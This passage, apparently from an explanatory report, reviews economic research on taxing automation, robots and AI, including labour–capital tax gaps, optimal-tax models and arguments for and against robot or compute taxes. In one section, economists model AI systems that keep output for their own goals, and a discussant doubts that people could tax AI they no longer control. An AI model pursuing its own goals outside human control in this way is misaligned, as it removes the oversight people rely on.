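This argument holds only if the worker is taxed proportionally more than the machine, because equal tax rates would not distort the firm's comparison of their costs. It also requires some lasting loss of work, because the government recovers its tax if the laid-off worker soon finds another job at the same pay.

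Acemoglu and colleagues measured the gap for the United States. For labour, they add the 15.3 percent payroll tax to an income tax of about 10 percent. That is the average income tax rate for earners below the 95th percentile, who hold most of the jobs that machines threaten. They also count 35 cents of each dollar employers spend on benefits as a tax, because research suggests workers value that dollar at 65 cents. The total is about 25.5 percent of what the employer pays. People without work also receive more public money, and counting this as a further tax on working raises the rate to 33.5 percent.

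The estimated tax rate on equipment and software is based on how much an investment has to earn before tax to give investors a normal return after tax. This depends on the corporate tax, how fast the firm can deduct the cost, whether it borrows, and the income taxes its owners and lenders pay. The estimated rate fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and faster deductions accounted for about half of the fall. After the 2017 tax law, it was about 5 percent.

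The labour tax rate applies to a worker's whole pay, but the capital tax rate applies only to the investor's return, which is a small part of what short-lived software costs. Software loses about a quarter of its value each year. If investors require a 4 percent return after tax, $100 of software costs the firm about $29 a year, and a 10 percent tax on the return accounts for only 44 cents of that. For a firm deciding whether to automate one task, the tax gap between labour and software is therefore wider than the gap between the two headline rates.

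### What changed in 2025

The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once, but only for a few years. The deductible share fell to 80 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2024, according to Barchart's *6 Major Ways the OBBB Affects Your Business Taxes*. The 2025 reconciliation act permanently restored the full deduction for property that firms put into use after 19 January 2025. The deduction also covers certain software, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *2025 Tax Act Key Changes for Businesses and Individuals*.

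The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* explains that deducting the whole cost of an investment at once makes investing cheaper. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) describes the act's changes to investment taxes as largely extending or restoring the 2017 provisions. The effective tax rate on equipment and software, calculated using the method of Acemoglu and colleagues, should therefore return to roughly its level after the 2017 law, about 5 percent.

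The change probably gives firms little new reason to replace people with software. In the example above, cutting the rate from 10 percent to 5 percent lowers the annual cost of $100 of software by about 23 cents. Most of the gap comes from the tax on pay.

In public debate, people often attribute the bias to tax deductions instead. ITEP, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, contrasts a company that buys a $500,000 machine and deducts it immediately with one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years and deducts the wages over ten years. But as Michel points out in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, wages are fully deductible in the year a firm pays them, so an immediate deduction gives machines the same treatment. This does not answer Acemoglu and colleagues, however, because their tax rate on labour consists mainly of payroll and income taxes, which do not apply to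 machines.

A better objection is that workers get a pension in return for part of the payroll tax. Counting half the tax as a pension contribution would lower the rate on labour to 18 or 19 percent, still far above the rate on equipment and software.

### Fixing the rates, or taxing automation instead

A gap between the tax rates on labor and capital can be justified, because a government that needs revenue should tax more heavily whatever responds less to tax. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent rise in after-tax pay increases hours worked by 0.7 percent (ε_L = 0.7), and that the same rise in the after-tax return on capital increases its supply by 0.65 percent (ε_K = 0.65). On these figures alone, the two rates should be nearly equal.

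The labour rate should be lower still because employment would be too low even without taxes. Most studies find that people who lose a job permanently earn 5 to 25 percent less, and Acemoglu and colleagues take the midpoint, 15 percent, as the amount by which a job pays more than the worker's alternative. The best rates on capital (t_K) and labour (t_L) then satisfy

t_K/(1 − t_K) = m/ε_K

t_L/(1 − t_L) = m/ε_L − 0.15(1 − m)

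where m is larger the more the government needs revenue. Their results imply that m is about 0.236. This gives 26.65 percent for capital and 18.22 percent for labour, almost the reverse of the actual system.

The table compares that reform with more limited ones. Changes are relative to the US tax system of the 2010s, and welfare is the equivalent percentage change in consumption.

| Reform | Labour rate | Capital rate | Automation tax | Employment | Welfare |
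|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10% | 0 | – | – |
| Optimal rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | 0 | +4.02% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +0.09% |
| Automation tax and lower capital rate | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax and lower labour rate | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +0.18% |

Under the optimal rates, machines displace 3.3 percent fewer workers. Welfare rises much less than employment because people who work more give up time they value.

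With an automation tax of 10.15 percent, a firm automates a task only if this cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. This tax is close to the per-unit tax of 0.10 in the worked example. The per-unit tax keeps people in 10 percent of positions, and firms forgo 0.005 in savings. Each worker in those positions pays 0.255 in labour tax. If these workers would otherwise have had no job, the government keeps 0.0255 in labour tax, about five times the forgone savings.

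When the tax rates on labour and capital are both optimal, the best automation tax is zero. The wage and the cost of capital then reflect the value of labour and capital to society, so firms that minimise their costs choose the right amount of automation. An automation tax is a substitute for changing those rates when the government cannot cut the labour tax, or cannot raise the capital tax because owners have political influence or would invest abroad.

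In the model, the best policy when the labour tax rate cannot fall is to combine the automation tax with a slightly lower capital tax. The lower capital tax encourages firms to use more machinery in tasks that machines already do well, which raises demand for the tasks that people do. A fixed charge per automated task suits this policy better than a percentage tax on machines, because the charge does not rise when a firm buys better equipment for a task it has already automated.

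Cutting payroll taxes is nevertheless the more direct remedy. In the model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01 percent, at a cost of $162,851 per job. A labour tax cut with the same total cost would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 per job. Combining a capital tax cut with an automation tax costs $67,316 per job.

The case depends heavily on how savers respond to taxes on capital. If the supply of capital were perfectly elastic, as economists often assume for a small country open to foreign investment, the best tax rate on capital under the formula would be zero, and low taxes on machines would no longer be a mistake. Acemoglu and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.65, based mainly on studies of wealth taxes in small European economies. They find that the US system is still biased against labour if the elasticity is 1. They also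 find that the gains from reform fall by about half if firms face obstacles to investment as large as the 15 percent distortion in the labour market.

Even with optimal tax rates, the government may have reason to redirect research if work on automation draws researchers away from inventions that create tasks for people. That would call for innovation policy, and a tax on firms that adopt existing machines is an indirect way to influence what researchers work on.

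### What replacing taxed workers costs the treasury

A gap between labour and capital taxes also matters to a government that cares only about its budget. Bastani and colleagues put the average tax rate across the 27 EU countries at 37.0 percent on labour income and 19.6 percent on capital income. At those rates, each percentage point of total income that shifts from workers to owners lowers tax revenue by 0.174 percent of total income.

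In the main scenario, the automation rate rises by 5 points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, which increases the government deficit by 0.79 points of value added (the total income that production generates). Wages also rise, which makes public services more expensive relative to other goods because they rely more on people. This adds a little under 0.1 points. Altogether, the deficit grows by 0.87 points, even though output rises by 12.3 percent.

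Tax revenue still grows in this scenario, but more slowly than output, while public services expand by 11.3 percent in line with household demand. The deficit would not change if governments held that expansion to 7.3 percent, and it would shrink by 1.54 points if they did not expand services at all. The strain on budgets therefore comes from a shrinking labour share together with voters who want better hospitals and schools as they get richer.

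The size of the tax gap explains most of the differences between countries. The gap is 7 points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg and 29 in Slovakia, where the deficit grows more than three times as much. Foreign ownership can increase the deficit further, because profits that go abroad escape the consumption tax and sometimes the capital tax. If foreign investors finance all the additional machines, the deficit grows even when public services do not. Bastani and colleagues assume that cash benefits keep pace with output, but if governments tied them to prices or wages instead, the saving would more than cover the larger deficit.

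The pattern in the United States is similar. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if the labour share stayed at its 2026 level.

Past automation did not consistently reduce tax revenue. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Robot adoption was associated with lower tax revenue until 2007 but had no measurable effect afterwards, and computers and communications equipment had no effect on total revenue in either period. They suggest that new jobs may eventually replace the tax base that early automation removes. They also find that average tax rates on labour and capital stayed roughly constant in most of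 these countries, so changes in taxation probably did not drive European automation, although a constant gap between the two rates could still have encouraged it.

The revenue loss is a weak reason to hold back automation in general. In the EU scenario, a tax that prevented all automation would mean forgoing 12 percent of output to avoid a revenue shortfall of less than 1 percent. Raising the capital tax rate from 19.6 to about 21.3 percent would cover the shortfall if investment did not fall in response. The loss matters more for the last tasks that firms automate, because automating them saves firms little but still loses the government a sizeable amount of tax. Closing the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital would remove the problem for those tasks too.

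### When laid-off workers cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi find a reason to slow automation that does not depend on the tax code. When firms automate an occupation, its workers lose income and recover only part of it as they move to other occupations. They cannot borrow enough against that recovery to avoid cutting their spending sharply in the meantime. They therefore value money now much more than the market interest rate implies. Firms discount future profits at that rate, which reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow freely.

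Slower automation can act like a loan to displaced workers who can't get one from a bank. Suppose it gives them $100 more this year and $105 less next year, while everyone else gets $100 less this year and $105 more next year. If the interest rate is 5 percent, the others are no worse off. A displaced worker who would pay 25 percent interest for a loan gains, because giving up $105 next year is like giving up only $84 today.

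The argument requires both that displaced workers change jobs slowly and that they have limited access to credit. If they could switch occupations immediately, their income would drop once and stay there, so they would have no later recovery to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, the timing of their income would not matter.

To find the size of the tax, Beraja and Zorzi fit a model to the US economy from 1980, when routine occupations accounted for 56 percent of employment. In the model, about 10 percent of workers change occupation each year, which lowers their productivity by 18 percent. Those who become unemployed between occupations stay unemployed for a little under four months on average. Workers can use savings and unemployment benefits but cannot borrow, and about a third have almost no savings. The wage gap between automated and other occupations grows as it did in US data,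 reaching half its eventual size within 15 years.

The best tax on automation investment starts at about 5 percent, peaks at 6.5 to 7 percent after a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. In the worked example, a 7 percent tax on both machine and integration costs would lower α from 0.70 to about 0.63.

Overall welfare rises by a small amount, equivalent to 0.20 percent of consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The calculation gives the government no motive to redistribute income, so these figures reflect the benefit of better timing. An October 2022 draft by Beraja and Zorzi had put the overall gain at about 4 percent, which shows how sensitive such estimates are to the way a model represents workers' lives.

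AI could strengthen or weaken the case for slowing automation. Beraja and Zorzi report larger gains from slowing it when the wage gap opens faster than in the past, and AI may well spread faster than earlier machines. They also observe that language-based AI tends to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. The case is weaker when the affected workers have savings or can borrow.

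Paying displaced workers enough to get through the transition would remove the hardship argument altogether. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth $19,116 over time to the average worker in an automated occupation would help as much as the tax does. The total would be about $1.1 trillion, and taxing other workers as much as the automation tax costs them would leave $923 billion unfunded. They contrast this with the $551 million that Congress budgeted in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition, but that programme is too small to show what a government could afford. The $923 billion is about 13 percent of one year's earnings in the model, and the government would spread it over decades.

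Even without such payments, the result does not require a net tax on automation. Many governments subsidise investment because firms also struggle to borrow, or because research benefits other firms. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that governments should temporarily reduce the subsidies for automation, as South Korea did with its tax credit, or require firms that automate to pay severance.

### Jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere

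Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere. A union may have bargained for the higher wage, a licence may keep competitors out, or the employer may pay extra so that staff work hard and stay. Economists call the excess a rent, a term they also use for unusually high returns on capital.

If a worker in such a job earns $67,500, the firm saves $7,500 by replacing her with a machine that costs $60,000. She could earn $50,000 elsewhere, which is also the value of what she would produce there. Society spends $60,000 on the machine and gains $50,000 of her work elsewhere, so it loses $10,000. The worker loses $17,500 in pay, and only $7,500 of that goes to the firm as profit.

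Firms gain most by automating jobs in which rents push up the wage, so they target these jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that this is the opposite of what would be best for society. High wages already lead firms to hire too few workers in these jobs, so an additional worker there would produce more than in a job without a rent. Automation reduces employment in these jobs even further.

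They look for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. If automation mainly removed high-rent jobs, the best-paid members of an exposed group, such as men of a certain age without a degree, should lose the most. They find the largest wage losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles within such groups. They also identify high-rent jobs more directly, as jobs in industries and occupations that pay similar people more, jobs whose loss causes a large fall in earnings, and jobs that people seldom quit. By these measures too, exposed groups moved out of high-rent work.

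On average, automation displaced people from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives, a premium economists call a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation lowered costs enough to raise US productivity by 3 percent over 36 years, but that the loss of jobs with high rents offset 60 to 90 percent of that gain, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 percent. They also attribute 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between demographic groups to automation, and about a fifth of that to lost rents.

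The estimate depends on separating rents from other reasons for high pay. If a job pays well because it is dangerous or needs a rare skill, the wage reflects a real cost or contribution, and a firm that automates to avoid paying it is not making a mistake. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for some of these differences, but rents will be difficult to identify in jobs that AI could automate. A programmer's salary may contain a rent, or it may be the price of a scarce skill that AI is making less scarce.

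Flexible pay would also remove the problem. The worker in the example would be better off staying if she earned more than $50,000, and the firm would rather keep her than buy the machine if it paid her less than $60,000. If they could agree on $55,000, she would keep her job and both would gain. Rents lead to excessive automation only when a contract, a regulation or the need to motivate staff prevents such a deal.

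Optimal tax rates on labour and capital would not solve this problem, because rents differ from job to job. A uniform per-unit tax is a poor fit for the same reason. If it were high enough to protect jobs with large rents, it would also block useful automation of jobs without rents. Subsidising employment in high-rent jobs or loosening licensing rules would address the cause, but looser rules would lower the pay of workers who benefit from the current ones.

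A government should not add up a separate charge for each of these problems, because firms would then pay twice for much of the same harm. Acemoglu and colleagues derive their 15 percent labour-market distortion from the earnings people lose after a layoff, and Acemoglu and Restrepo use the same kind of loss as evidence of rents.

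## The case against taxing automation

Most opponents of automation taxes accept that machines can make some workers poorer, but they object to the tax as a remedy. Drawing on a theory older than the debate about robots, they argue that firms should produce as cheaply as they can and that the government should tax incomes, profits or spending to help those who lose.

### Why the best taxes leave machines alone

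Diamond and Mirrlees (1971), in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, asked how a government should raise money and reduce inequality when it cannot give each person a fixed tax bill. It must then tax work or spending, which changes what people do and causes some waste. They proved that if the government sets these taxes as well as it can, the economy should still get as much output as possible from its inputs, a condition called production efficiency. Firms should therefore pay no tax on what they buy from each other, including machines.

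The proof starts by supposing that the best possible taxes lead firms to use their inputs wastefully. The economy could then produce more with the same inputs. The government could pay every household a slightly larger grant, and firms could meet the extra demand by ending the waste. Everyone would be better off, so those taxes cannot have been the best ones.

Suppose an engineer and a clerk together produce $100,000 of output a year and each earns $50,000. A new machine can do the clerk's work for $20,000 a year, and the clerk could produce and earn $30,000 a year in a shop. If the firm buys the machine, competition for engineers raises the engineer's pay to $80,000. Total income rises by $10,000, because the clerk produces $30,000 in the shop and the machine costs $20,000. A $30,000 tax on the machine would save the clerk's job at the old wage but prevent that gain.

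| Policy | Engineer | Clerk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the machine | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| No tax | $80,000 | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| Tax the engineer $25,000 and pay it to the clerk | $55,000 | $55,000 | $110,000 |

The last policy is better for both the engineer and the clerk than the machine tax, but it requires the government to tax engineers without taxing clerks. Diamond and Mirrlees assume that the government can set a separate tax rate for every good households buy and every kind of labour they sell. If it had to tax both people's income at the same rate and split the revenue equally between them, it would need a rate of 80 percent to bring the clerk back to $50,000. The engineer might then work much less.

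They also assume that private owners keep no pure profit, either because competition eliminates it or because the government takes it. If owners could keep untaxed profits, a tax on machines might be a useful way to tax those profits indirectly. Finally, they assume that markets are competitive and that prices reflect any harm firms do to households. This rules out the job rents that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

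The hardship argument is weaker. Diamond and Mirrlees expected their result to hold even if people can save but not borrow. A government with enough other taxes and payments would support displaced workers directly. In Beraja and Zorzi's own calculations, wage supplements could help those workers as much as a tax on automation.

Advocates of an automation tax can accept the theorem but reply that no government has all these taxes or sets them optimally. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that existing US taxes are far from optimal, and the economists who defend a temporary robot tax assume a government that cannot tax each kind of labour separately.

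### Taxing consumption instead

Korinek and Lockwood apply the theorem to an economy in which AI does more and more of the work but people still consume most of the output. Labour taxes then raise a shrinking share of output. If a 1 percent rise in after-tax pay makes people work 0.5 percent more, their formula implies that labour taxes can raise at most 49 percent of output when workers receive 65 percent of income. When workers receive 20 percent, the maximum is 18 percent, less than the roughly 25 percent of GDP that all US taxes raise today.

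Some opponents of an automation tax would rely mainly on taxing consumption instead. A 25 percent tax on spending has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-off 20 percent levy on existing wealth, so it reaches people who own AI companies as well as people who work. These opponents estimate that a flat tax of about 37.5 percent on all consumption could replace every current US tax.

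A consumption tax also discourages investment less. If savings earn 5 percent a year, a 20 percent tax on that return reduces what $100 grows to over 20 years from $265 to $219. The saver loses 17 percent of what she could have spent, but would lose only about 1 percent if she spent the money after a year. The tax therefore penalises the long-term saving that pays for machines and data centres. A constant consumption tax takes the same share whenever she spends. Korinek and Lockwood would add heavy taxes on rents, such as monopoly profits in AI or the income from a dataset that nobody can copy, because the activities that earn them would go ahead anyway.

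They judge each proposed AI tax by whether it falls on consumption or on production. They advise against a robot tax or a compute tax (a tax on computing hardware or its use) at this stage because both make productive investment more expensive. They favour taxing robot services for households, such as cleaning or personal care. They would also accept a tax on the tokens consumers use with chatbots, but only if businesses are exempt.

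Because of that exemption, the proposed token tax would not slow the replacement of workers. A company that replaces its call-centre staff with AI buys tokens as a business input, so it would pay no tax on them and its automation rate would stay at α = s/k.

*The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article by Korinek and Lockwood for general readers, compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. It discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and states that Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Anthropic, which develops Claude, sells AI to businesses and would benefit from the exemption. However, the exemption follows from a theorem published half a century before Anthropic existed, and AI companies would have less reason to welcome the heavy taxes on monopoly profits.

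Korinek and Lockwood do not rule out all taxes on machines. They accept some tax on the ordinary return to capital if inequality is high and evasion or administrative costs limit consumption taxes. They also describe work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that supports taxing labour-displacing technologies. When redistribution is costly, such a tax can raise wages by leading inventors to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Stiglitz probably offer the best reply to Korinek and Lockwood's own position, because they accept that the tax makes production less efficient and weigh that loss against the cost of redistributing income later. The policy stops working once machines can do almost everything, because no tool then makes human labour valuable enough.

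### When AI systems keep what they produce

Korinek and Lockwood change their advice for an economy in which most output no longer goes to human consumption. AI systems might use the output for their own goals, or a few owners who already have all they want might reinvest nearly all of it. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of what the economy produces, so taxes on robots and computing would become useful.

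In the model of this stage, an AI system owns all the capital and spends part of its resources on its own goals. The government takes a fixed share of what is left for people to live on, and the AI reinvests the rest. A larger share gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. In the simplest version, the best share equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year.

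In this version, the AI's productivity does not affect the best tax rate. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the money less, and the two effects cancel out. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, and the capital would grow by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent. Either way, the tax depends on how much capital the AI system has, not on how many tasks it has taken from workers.

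Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that governments will probably tax consumption more, but considers this a modest change because most rich countries already have a value-added tax. He doubts that people could tax AI systems they no longer controlled. If people were still in control, he would worry less than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital, because in a world of abundance some lost investment would matter little, and taxing the owners might help the public accept the economic system as legitimate. His legitimacy argument supports taxing rich owners, which a profit tax could do without charging firms for each task they automate.

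Weinzierl thinks the larger problem will be what people do once they are displaced. He doubts that a universal basic income would be enough and would rather subsidise work, including meaningful work that pays little today. Korinek and Lockwood answer that making payments conditional on work improves welfare only if work has benefits that people ignore when they decide whether to work, such as social ties, political stability or daily structure.

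### A long-run estimate for the United States

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) calculates the best long-run robot tax in a model of the US economy. In the model, the richest 1 percent own all the capital and do all the saving. Of the workers, 45 percent are skilled and 55 percent unskilled. Automation capital, which includes robots and AI, replaces unskilled workers but makes skilled workers more valuable.

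Nakatani and Miyamoto set the model's initial tax rates to match US revenue in 2014. They then make automation capital 50 percent more productive, let the economy settle, and find the best rate for one tax at a time. If a tax change raises extra revenue, the government pays it to unskilled workers.

| Tax | Initial rate | Best rate | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation capital (robot tax) | 0 | 0 | – |
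| Capital income | 2.2% | 0 | 0.13% |
| Unskilled wages | 18.4% | 12.2% | 0.16% |
| Consumption | 5.3% | 3.8% | 0.33% |

In the model, the best robot tax is zero because owners can respond by investing less. They require a return of about 6.4 percent a year, and robots lose 15 percent of their value each year. Before other taxes, $100 of robots therefore has to earn about $21.40 a year. An annual tax of 2 percent of the robots' value raises this to $23.40, so owners cut back on robots until the remaining ones earn that much. Skilled workers lose because they have fewer machines to work with. Unskilled workers gain at low tax rates, but the other groups' losses outweigh this gain in the overall measure of welfare.

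That measure adds up percentage changes in consumption across the population, so a 1 percent loss for a skilled worker cancels a 1 percent gain for an unskilled one. By that measure, all three tax cuts in the table are improvements, even though each leaves unskilled workers worse off than at the initial rate. A government that cared more about workers replaced by machines could use the same model and reasonably choose a small robot tax.

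Nakatani and Miyamoto find that the best robot tax is still zero when robots can replace unskilled workers more easily. In their main calculation, if unskilled labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to robots, firms increase the number of robots per unskilled worker by 1.9 percent. They also try much higher values for this increase, up to 20 percent. Above a certain point, the government should raise the consumption tax instead of cutting it and pay the revenue to unskilled workers, who then gain significantly.

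These results compare economies that have finished adjusting, so they cannot rule out a temporary tax during the transition. The result for capital income also depends on its low initial tax rate. Nakatani and Miyamoto report that the best rate becomes positive if they start by taxing capital and labour income equally, but they do not publish those figures.

### Growth and who shares in it

The public argument began in February 2017, when Bill Gates proposed taxing a robot at a similar level to the worker it replaces. Summers (2017), a former US Treasury secretary, replied in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* with an example in which 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them from building the robots, and society would lose whatever the other 50 people could have produced. He would let output grow and use taxes and transfers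 to protect the displaced workers.

Gates renewed his proposal in August 2026. He answered such criticism by saying that opponents overlook the wider value of work, and that a society made richer by innovation can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). In the basic model, a low tax does cost little, because firms forgo very little in savings.

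If work has value beyond its pay, that is a reason to support jobs in general, but a tax on machines protects only the jobs that machines threaten. Summers suggests wage subsidies for groups that struggle to find work, and possibly public employment. Bruegel's *Taxing robots* (2017) summarizes the debate at the time, including proposals to cut payroll taxes for low earners and to share capital income more widely.

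The advocates' best reply is that workers need actual compensation, which governments often fail to provide. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that a full compensation scheme would fall $923 billion short, which shows how large the task is. However, an automation tax also needs political support, and it helps people who have already lost their jobs only if the government spends the revenue on them.

Summers also argues that innovators capture only a small part of the benefit they create, so new technology deserves subsidies as much as taxes. This is a good argument for supporting invention, but a weaker one for supporting a company that installs the same customer-service software as thousands of others, because that company adds little new knowledge. Taxing the software's users would still reduce the reward for inventing it, so the argument partly applies to them too.

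Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* makes a broader version of the growth argument. Governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, but computing also contributes to medical advances, translation and engineering. A compute tax would raise the cost of every use of computing to discourage one. Gates would exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper, but an AI system may make a hospital cheaper to run by replacing its clerks.

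### Why single out robots?

Summers asks why a government would tax robots but not boarding-pass kiosks, word processors or mobile banking. Even vaccines destroy jobs, because fewer people need treatment. He doubts that experts could separate technology that saves labour from technology that makes workers more productive, or that the US tax authority could apply the distinction. The economist Robert Seamans argued in 2017 that taxing robots that complement workers would reduce hiring and wage growth.

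A per-unit tax on automated tasks avoids part of this objection. It would treat a kiosk and a robot alike if each took over the same task, and it would not tax a tool that only helps someone work faster. But the tax authority would have to decide whether a machine had taken over a task, which may be harder than identifying a robot.

Another reply is to tax labour and capital equally instead of singling out technologies. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists this as an alternative to a robot tax. Governments would not need to list the machines that destroy jobs, so this would address the objection that a robot tax is arbitrary. It would address the objection about discouraging investment less well, because it would also apply to machines that help workers.

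Michel, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that taxes on AI inputs accumulate as goods pass from one firm to the next. Consumers then pay a hidden tax that depends on how many stages production has. This problem is most serious for percentage taxes, because each firm can pay tax on a price that already includes its suppliers' taxes. A fixed charge applies once to each automated task, but it still makes products with many automated tasks relatively expensive.

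He also argues that the tax base is too small. Even a 100 percent tax on the $1.4 trillion of AI spending in one optimistic forecast for 2027 would not cover the current federal deficit. That is a strong objection to replacing income tax with a compute tax, but a per-unit tax can raise more than firms spend on machines. In the worked example, a tax of 0.3 raises 0.12 per task position, exactly what the firm then spends on machines, and it would raise more than the firm spends if machines became cheaper. A small base also matters little if the purpose of the tax is to change what firms automate.

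### Relocation and timing

Summers and Michel both warn that production would move abroad. A country that taxed its data centres would probably lose some of them, because companies can run AI models in one country for customers in another. Advocates can respond by proposing a tax on the sale instead. Lucas Irwin proposes a surcharge when a customer buys the use of a model, according to *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, INET Oxford's announcement of an October 2026 talk. Companies could not avoid a charge on domestic customers by moving their servers abroad.

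A firm that uses AI could avoid the tax by moving the work abroad. An insurer, for example, could close its domestic claims office and buy the same service from a foreign company that uses AI and pays no such tax. The country would then lose both the jobs and the tax revenue, unless it also taxed imported services according to how much automation went into them, which would be very hard to observe. This risk is much smaller for work that must be done near the customer, such as cleaning a building or stocking a shop.

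The Reason Foundation also thinks it is too early to redesign taxes for mass displacement that may never happen, and it would keep tax policy flexible. The argument for acting early is that automation is hard to reverse, so a later tax would rarely lead firms to rehire. Waiting therefore makes the tax much less effective at protecting existing jobs, but this does little harm if displaced workers soon find comparable work.

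## The case for a temporary tax to reduce inequality

In the example of the engineer and the clerk, the government could help the clerk by taxing the engineer, without taxing the machine. This is harder in practice because tax authorities know what people earn but not what kind of work they could do. Some economists therefore defend a tax on machines even when firms automate efficiently. The tax makes routine workers, such as bookkeepers and machine operators, more expensive to replace, which raises their wages before any redistribution through the income tax.

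### How a tax on machines reaches routine workers

Suppose a programmer can earn $50 an hour and a clerk $20. The clerk works 2,000 hours a year for $40,000, and the government wants to supplement that income. It cannot reserve the payment for clerks, so everyone who reports an income of $40,000 receives it. The programmer can earn that much in 800 hours. If the payment is large enough, she will cut her hours to 800, and the government will lose the tax on the rest of her work. This limits how much it can give to clerks, a limit economists call an incentive constraint.

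If the government taxes machines that do clerical work, firms will pay a clerk more before they switch to a machine, so the clerk's wage rises, say to $21. Firms also buy fewer of these machines, which do the routine work around programmers. That makes programmers less productive, so their wage falls, say to $49. The clerk now earns $42,000 a year, and a programmer would need to work 857 hours to earn the same. Reducing her hours has become less attractive to the programmer, so the government can pay clerks more without causing her to work less.

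But the tax also leads firms to use people for some tasks that machines would do more cheaply. As in the basic model, cutting the tax to a tenth cuts this waste to a hundredth, but cuts the effect on wages only to about a tenth. So if the incentive constraint limits what the government can do for clerks, some tax on machines is worth the waste, although the best rate may be very low.

The production-efficiency theorem does not rule out a temporary tax on automation, because it assumes a separate tax rate for each kind of labour. But the tax reduces inequality only if it changes relative wages. If one hour of a programmer's time could always replace two and a half hours of a clerk's, the ratio of their wages would stay at 2.5 whatever machines cost, and taxing machines would only waste output.

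### A tax that ends when older workers retire

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, work out how large such a tax should be and how long it should last. They use the word robot for anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, so office software counts too. In the simplest version of their model, a robot can do any routine task as well as a person. Firms then employ both only if both cost the same:

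routine wage = (1 + t)c

Here c is the cost of the machine and t is a percentage tax on it. The tax raises the routine wage by the same percentage and lowers the non-routine wage. With the paper's figures for the United States, a 5.1 percent tax lowers non-routine wages by about 5.2 percent. If nobody changes their hours, the wasted output equals about 0.27 percent of non-routine pay, and doubling the tax would raise it to nearly 1 percent.

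This version probably overstates how much the tax helps. Where machines are a poorer substitute for people, or where integration is the main cost, a 5 percent increase in the price of machines would raise routine wages by less than 5 percent.

The full model adds a choice of career. People work for four decades and are retired for two. When they start work, they choose a routine or a non-routine occupation and cannot change it later. Learning non-routine skills is harder for some than for others. Guerreiro and colleagues choose the model's parameters to match the pay gap between the two groups in US data from 1987 to 2017 and the share of workers in each. They then look for the combination of income taxes and robot tax that gives the highest total welfare from 2018 onwards.

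The best robot tax is 5.1 percent of the purchase price in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the second decade and 0.6 percent in the third. It is zero from 2048, by which time everyone who chose an occupation before 2018 has retired.

The tax ends because the government has to treat young people differently from older workers. It can support older routine workers generously because their occupation is already fixed. If it promised the same support to people who have yet to choose an occupation, fewer of them would learn non-routine skills. The best plan for the young therefore leaves most of the pay gap between routine and non-routine work in place as a reward for training. With so little redistribution, non-routine workers have no incentive to cut their hours to qualify for support. The robot tax served only to weaken that incentive, so it is no longer needed.

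Under the best plan, 88 percent of people starting work between 2018 and 2027 choose non-routine occupations, compared with 71 percent under existing taxes. The workforce as a whole changes slowly. In that decade, 67 percent of all workers are in non-routine jobs, compared with 63 percent under existing taxes, and the difference does not reach 12 percentage points until the decade starting in 2048.

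This result depends heavily on workers being able to retrain. If the numbers of routine and non-routine workers followed a fixed path whatever the government did, the best robot tax would be higher and would approach zero only gradually. Earlier work by the economists Slavík and Yazici supports a permanent tax on equipment that rises over time, but their model leaves out changes of occupation and technical progress. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that progress alone would eventually remove the case for the tax, because machines would become so cheap that routine workers would stop working, leaving no wages for the tax to support.

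The robot tax raises welfare by the equivalent of 0.21 percent of consumption, compared with the best income tax on its own. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2 percent, and older non-routine workers lose about as much. The tax therefore makes a large transfer between people who are already in work, even though the total gain is small. Whether that transfer is worthwhile depends on how much weight a government gives to the losers from automation, and Guerreiro and colleagues weight everyone equally.

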